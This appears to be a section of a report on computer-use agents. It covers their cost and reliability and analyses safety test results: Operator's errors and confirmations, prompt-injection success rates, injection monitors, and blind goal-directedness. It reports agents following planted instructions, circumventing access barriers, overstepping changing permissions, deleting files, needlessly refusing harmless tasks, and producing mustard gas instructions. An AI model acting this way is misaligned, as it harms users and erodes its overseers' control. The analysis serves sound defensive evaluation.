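Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025) tested the framework Agent S3 with GPT-5 on OSWorld. The agent completed 62.6% of the tasks in a single attempt, but when it made four attempts at each task, at least one succeeded on 74.7%. It therefore failed in some runs at tasks that it completed in others.

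The agent was still much more consistent than it would have been if every task had been equally hard. With a 62.6% chance of success on every attempt, it would have solved 98% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Many tasks were therefore either ones it could solve reliably or ones it could not solve.

Running several attempts and choosing the best can help only on tasks that an agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. GRPO can also learn only from these tasks, so RL could make agents more consistent without teaching them to do anything new. The Agent S3 results do not show whether this has happened.

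### Time, wasted steps and cost

UI-TARS-2 took an average of 4.0 seconds per step, or 2.5 seconds after ByteDance compressed the model. People doing OS-Omni tasks averaged 67.5 steps in 201 seconds, or about 3 seconds per step. An agent's total time on a task therefore depends heavily on how many steps it needs. At 4 seconds each, 318 steps would take about 21 minutes.

Agents may take about twice as many steps as people on the original OSWorld benchmark. Shen and colleagues give a human reference average of 15 steps, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of about 30 for agents. This comparison is only rough, because the two papers may count steps differently. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a benchmark called OSWorld-Human compares agents' steps and completion times with those of people on the same tasks.

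Not all the extra steps are mistakes. On OSWorld 2.0, 13.9% of all actions were waiting. Agents can save time by issuing several actions before they look at the screen again. Opus 4.8 cut its average from 190 rounds to 103 this way, and its completion rate rose slightly, from 18.5% to 20.6%.

Reasoning can make even a short run expensive. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 74.8% of tasks at $9.56 per task, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna completed 74.4% at $0.51 per task.

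On long tasks, users also pay for failed attempts. Each OSWorld 2.0 attempt by Opus 4.8 cost about $72, even with several actions per round. It completed 20.6% of tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $25.50 per attempt and completed 13.0%, or about $196 per completed task. These figures exclude the time a person would need to check which attempts succeeded.

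## Costly mistakes and manipulation by web pages

An agent that leaves a task unfinished wastes time and money, but one that does the wrong thing can cause lasting damage, for example by emailing a private file to a stranger. This damage comes either from the agent's own mistakes or from prompt injection, in which the agent obeys instructions planted in a page or message.

### Operator's mistakes without safeguards

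Before launching Operator, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were harder to undo or potentially severe:

- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- On two occasions, it wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk.
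- It put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

At this rate, someone who gave the agent one task a day would experience a serious mistake about every three weeks. The estimate is rough because five errors in 100 prompts are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%. The errors also vary greatly in severity. A wrong meal is a minor expense, but a medication reminder with the wrong date could harm the user's health, and the user might not notice it until after missing a dose.

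### Confirmations and their price

OpenAI's main remedy was to train Operator to ask the user for confirmation before it finalises an action that affects the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

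OpenAI did not explain how it arrived at 90%. A confirmation prevents a mistake only if the agent asks for it and the user spots the problem. If the agent asks 92% of the time, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes it asks about to reduce the risk by 90%. Catching 80% would reduce the risk by 74%. People who approve dozens of correct actions may stop reading the requests carefully, so the benefit in daily use could be smaller than OpenAI's figure.

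The 92% also doesn't account for needless questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% on this test despite being almost useless. OpenAI did not report how often Operator interrupted users unnecessarily.

Operator also refused some tasks outright, including bank transactions and high-stakes decisions, and did so 94% of the time in a synthetic test. On a test developed for ChatGPT, it avoided needlessly refusing harmless requests only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

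OpenAI added a *watch mode* for sensitive sites such as email services, which pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This gives the user a chance to stop a mistake, but having to keep watching removes much of the reason for delegating the work.

### What the 23% injection rate measures

OpenAI tested Operator's resistance to prompt injection on 31 scenarios that a program could check. The model followed the planted instructions in 62% of scenarios with no mitigations, 47% with only warnings added to its prompt, and 23% (about seven scenarios) after the final training. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

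OpenAI measured the 23% rate on scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model. The rate is therefore higher than it would be on a random sample of attacks, and it is not the chance that a malicious page will hijack Operator. It also doesn't measure how often users encounter attacks.

The selection can also make a new model look safer than it is. If a scenario fools the agent half the time, it could enter the test after one failure, and an unchanged model would still pass it half the time on a second try. The test also uses attacks that worked on earlier versions, whereas a real attacker could look for weaknesses in the current one. It is therefore better suited to comparing mitigations than to estimating the danger to users.

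OpenAI added a separate monitor that examines the screen and pauses the agent if it detects a suspected injection. It caught 99% of 77 attacks from human testing sessions, missing one borderline case that had not fooled Operator. After one of these sessions turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% within a day. The 79% may be a better guide to how the monitor performs against attacks its developers have not yet seen.

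The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If false alarms occurred independently, about one in ten 30-screen tasks would trigger at least one. If attacks were as rare as one in every 10,000 screens, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each attack it caught.

### From o3 Operator to ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, OpenAI repeated the tests on the o3 version of Operator, which it had trained on additional safety data for computer use. It reported that the model asked for confirmation in 94% of the relevant cases, up from 92%, and did so for every financial transaction in the test. Needless refusals fell from 30% to 13% on a set of agent tasks. Susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one of the 31 scenarios.

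For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI replaced the single injection score with several narrower ones and measured both Operator models on most of them. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model behaved correctly without the surrounding monitors and other protections.

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 82 | 89 | 95 |
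| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Not fetching private data for an attacker | 58 | 75 | 67 |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 90.8 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92 | 98 | 89 |

ChatGPT agent was better than o3 Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse on both tests of data theft. It also had a terminal and access to connected accounts, so a successful attack could do more damage. Failure rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. The first Operator failed 23% of the time on the original set and 42% on the test of fetching private data.

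According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before all the financial transactions and 99.9% of the high-stakes messages in its tests, so most of the confirmations it missed were for less critical actions. OpenAI believes that faults in the test made the overall score of 91.0% lower than it should be.

### OpenAI's results in 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI was using different tests, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Agents work in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management applications, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items can lead to mistakes. Each task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a *confirmation policy*, written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The table shows how often the models caused unintended outcomes, in percent.

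| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data disclosure | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's, which was already low. For Sol, it cut unauthorised transactions by about 80%, but data disclosure and unauthorised messages by only a little over a third each. Data disclosure may be harder to prevent than purchases because an agent can easily tell when to ask for confirmation of a purchase, but may not recognise pasting too much into a shared document as disclosure.

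These rates can't be compared with Operator's 13 errors in 100 prompts, because OpenAI designed the newer tasks to provoke mistakes. Astra's rates may be lower partly because it was aware of being tested. In simulated coding work, its reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 8.8% of runs, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

Agents can also overstep their limits during long periods of work. OpenAI's *dots* are always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which what they were allowed to do often changed without an explicit announcement. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches in this test.

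OpenAI retired some older injection tests because recent models passed them almost perfectly. On its current internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan used a harder measure based on 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate computers. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol.

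Repeated attempts explain part of the gap between the two tests. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an 8.5% success rate after 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. That is still almost three times Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's test, so the attacks probably also differed in strength.

OpenAI tested dots in 100 runs, sending 500 simulated emails in each. In total, 16,600 of the emails were malicious, and OpenAI recorded no successful attacks. Human testers found weaknesses, but exploiting them typically took considerable preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques that combined several channels. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. Dots also work through connected tools, so these results are only partial evidence about agents that rely on the screen.

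### Anthropic's and Google's results

In tests published by Anthropic, prompt injections succeeded much more often against its agents that operate a graphical interface than against those that write code. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

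If the attempts had been independent, a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt would have risen to 79% after eight. The actual rise was much slower, which suggests that the model's resistance varied greatly between scenarios and that in some it resisted every attempt. Users can't assume they are in one of those scenarios, so the success rate after many attempts is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying.

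Safeguards around a model can reduce successful attacks more than switching models does. In a browser test with an automated attacker, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 without external safeguards. With improved safeguards, the rates fell to 1.9% and 1.4%.

Later models did not improve steadily. VentureBeat reports a hijacking rate of 31% for a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 before safeguards were applied. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The article ties this result to Anthropic's own software, which includes safeguards, so both the safeguards and a better model may have contributed to the drop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists resistance to prompt injection, including in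 computer and browser use, among the model's largest safety gains over Opus 4.8.

The Decoder reports that in a general injection test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This result does not show that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, whose figure was 8.5%, because the two developers may have used different attacks and safeguards.

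Google has disclosed less. According to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the company trained the model against simulated attacks and offers business customers two optional safeguards. One asks users to approve sensitive or irreversible actions, and the other stops the task when it detects an injection. VentureBeat's comparison of the developers' safety documents lists no published injection test for the Gemini 3 models. The available outside evidence is old and imprecise. In a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attack rates were as high as 92% for a group of models that included Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The test was not specific to agents that use a screen.

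### Agents that press on regardless

An agent can also cause harm by carrying out an innocent request too literally. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied what they call *blind goal-directedness*, the tendency to pursue a goal without considering whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop, 30 for each of three kinds of problem.

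In some tasks, the danger appears only when the agent reads the material. In one, the user asks it to copy a text file into a comment on a colleague's post, but the file contains a death threat. Other tasks leave out important details. An agent told to run "a script" that tidies a folder finds two, and often picks one by its name without reading it, and that script deletes all the files. The remaining tasks are contradictory or impossible. When asked to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (disk space that serves as extra memory), some agents failed in the graphical interface, then used powerful terminal commands that left the virtual machine unable to start.

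A model judged whether each agent showed the tendency and whether it fully carried out the undesired action. Shayegani and colleagues took this approach from OS-Harm, an earlier safety benchmark for computer-use agents, whose developers had argued that fixed rules can't anticipate every way an agent may do harm. On 48 runs that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with them 93.75% of the time. The table shows results for eight of the nine models, as percentages of tasks.

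| Model | Showed blind goal-directedness | Carried out the undesired action |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 57.7 |
| o4-mini | 86.6 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.4 | 21.1 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 73.3 | 43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5 | 35.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3 | 38.9 |

The average across all nine models was 80.8%. The team refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so this figure does not represent the rate in everyday work. The small model Qwen2.5-7B rarely completed undesired actions but attempted them about as often as GPT-4.1. It did less harm mainly because it was less capable, so better training at computer tasks could make such a model more dangerous even if it attempted undesired actions no more often. Prompts that told the agents to consider safety and context, or to reflect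 before acting, reduced the problem but left substantial risk.

These were 2025 models, and OpenAI's 2026 tests suggest some progress on a related problem. OpenAI reports that when agents in a simulated workplace met a barrier such as an access-denied error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. In another test, a browsing agent came across a message board with instructions to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

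### Whether rewarding success makes agents reckless

RL could plausibly cause such behaviour. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at placing an order in a training environment with no user to answer questions. In four attempts it stops to ask for confirmation, never finishes, and gets a reward of 0. In the other four it places the order without asking and gets a reward of 1. GRPO then gives every action in the successful attempts an advantage of +1 and every action in the others −1, which would teach the agent not to ask.

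A checker can also miss damage outside the task. If the script checks only whether the order went through, an agent that deletes unrelated emails along the way still earns the full reward. RL would not discourage the deletions, though it would not favour them for their own sake either. Similarly, if every training task is possible, the agent never earns a reward for recognising that a request is impossible and stopping.

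Developers can also use rewards to teach caution, for example by simulating a user who answers questions and penalising unauthorised actions. OpenAI credits part of Astra's better behaviour to changes in how it graded the model during RL. The effect of RL on these failures therefore depends on whether developers reward agents only for task success or also for staying within their permissions.

Shayegani and colleagues found less blind goal-directedness in models trained for computer use, among which they count the two Claude models, than in general models. This result does not support the idea that computer-use training generally makes agents more reckless. However, the lower rates could come entirely from safety training, since OpenAI also trained its computer-use model to ask for confirmation and refuse risky tasks. The general models were also not earlier versions of the specialised ones,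 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of computer-use training.

Evidence from Anthropic's models is similarly indirect. Anthropic observed more "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" in Claude Opus 4.6 than in its predecessor, but did not attribute it to RL. In early tests, the model helped with some harmful requests in a graphical interface that it rarely or never helped with in text conversations. In one case, it used a spreadsheet to write instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic concluded that its standard safety training probably works less well in graphical interfaces, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. A gap in safety training is therefore a possible cause, separate from any effect of rewarding success.

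In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi suggests that the later model lost some of its resistance to prompt injection because Anthropic had removed training on such situations to avoid making the model dishonest. If that is right, a developer's omissions from training can matter as much as the behavior it rewards, but this is a commentator's explanation, not an experimental result.

None of these tests compares the same model before and after RL for task success while holding safety training constant. Researchers could do this by training two versions of a pre-RL agent, one for success alone and one with added penalties for unauthorised actions, then testing both versions and the original on the tasks from *Just Do It!?* and a new set of injection attempts.
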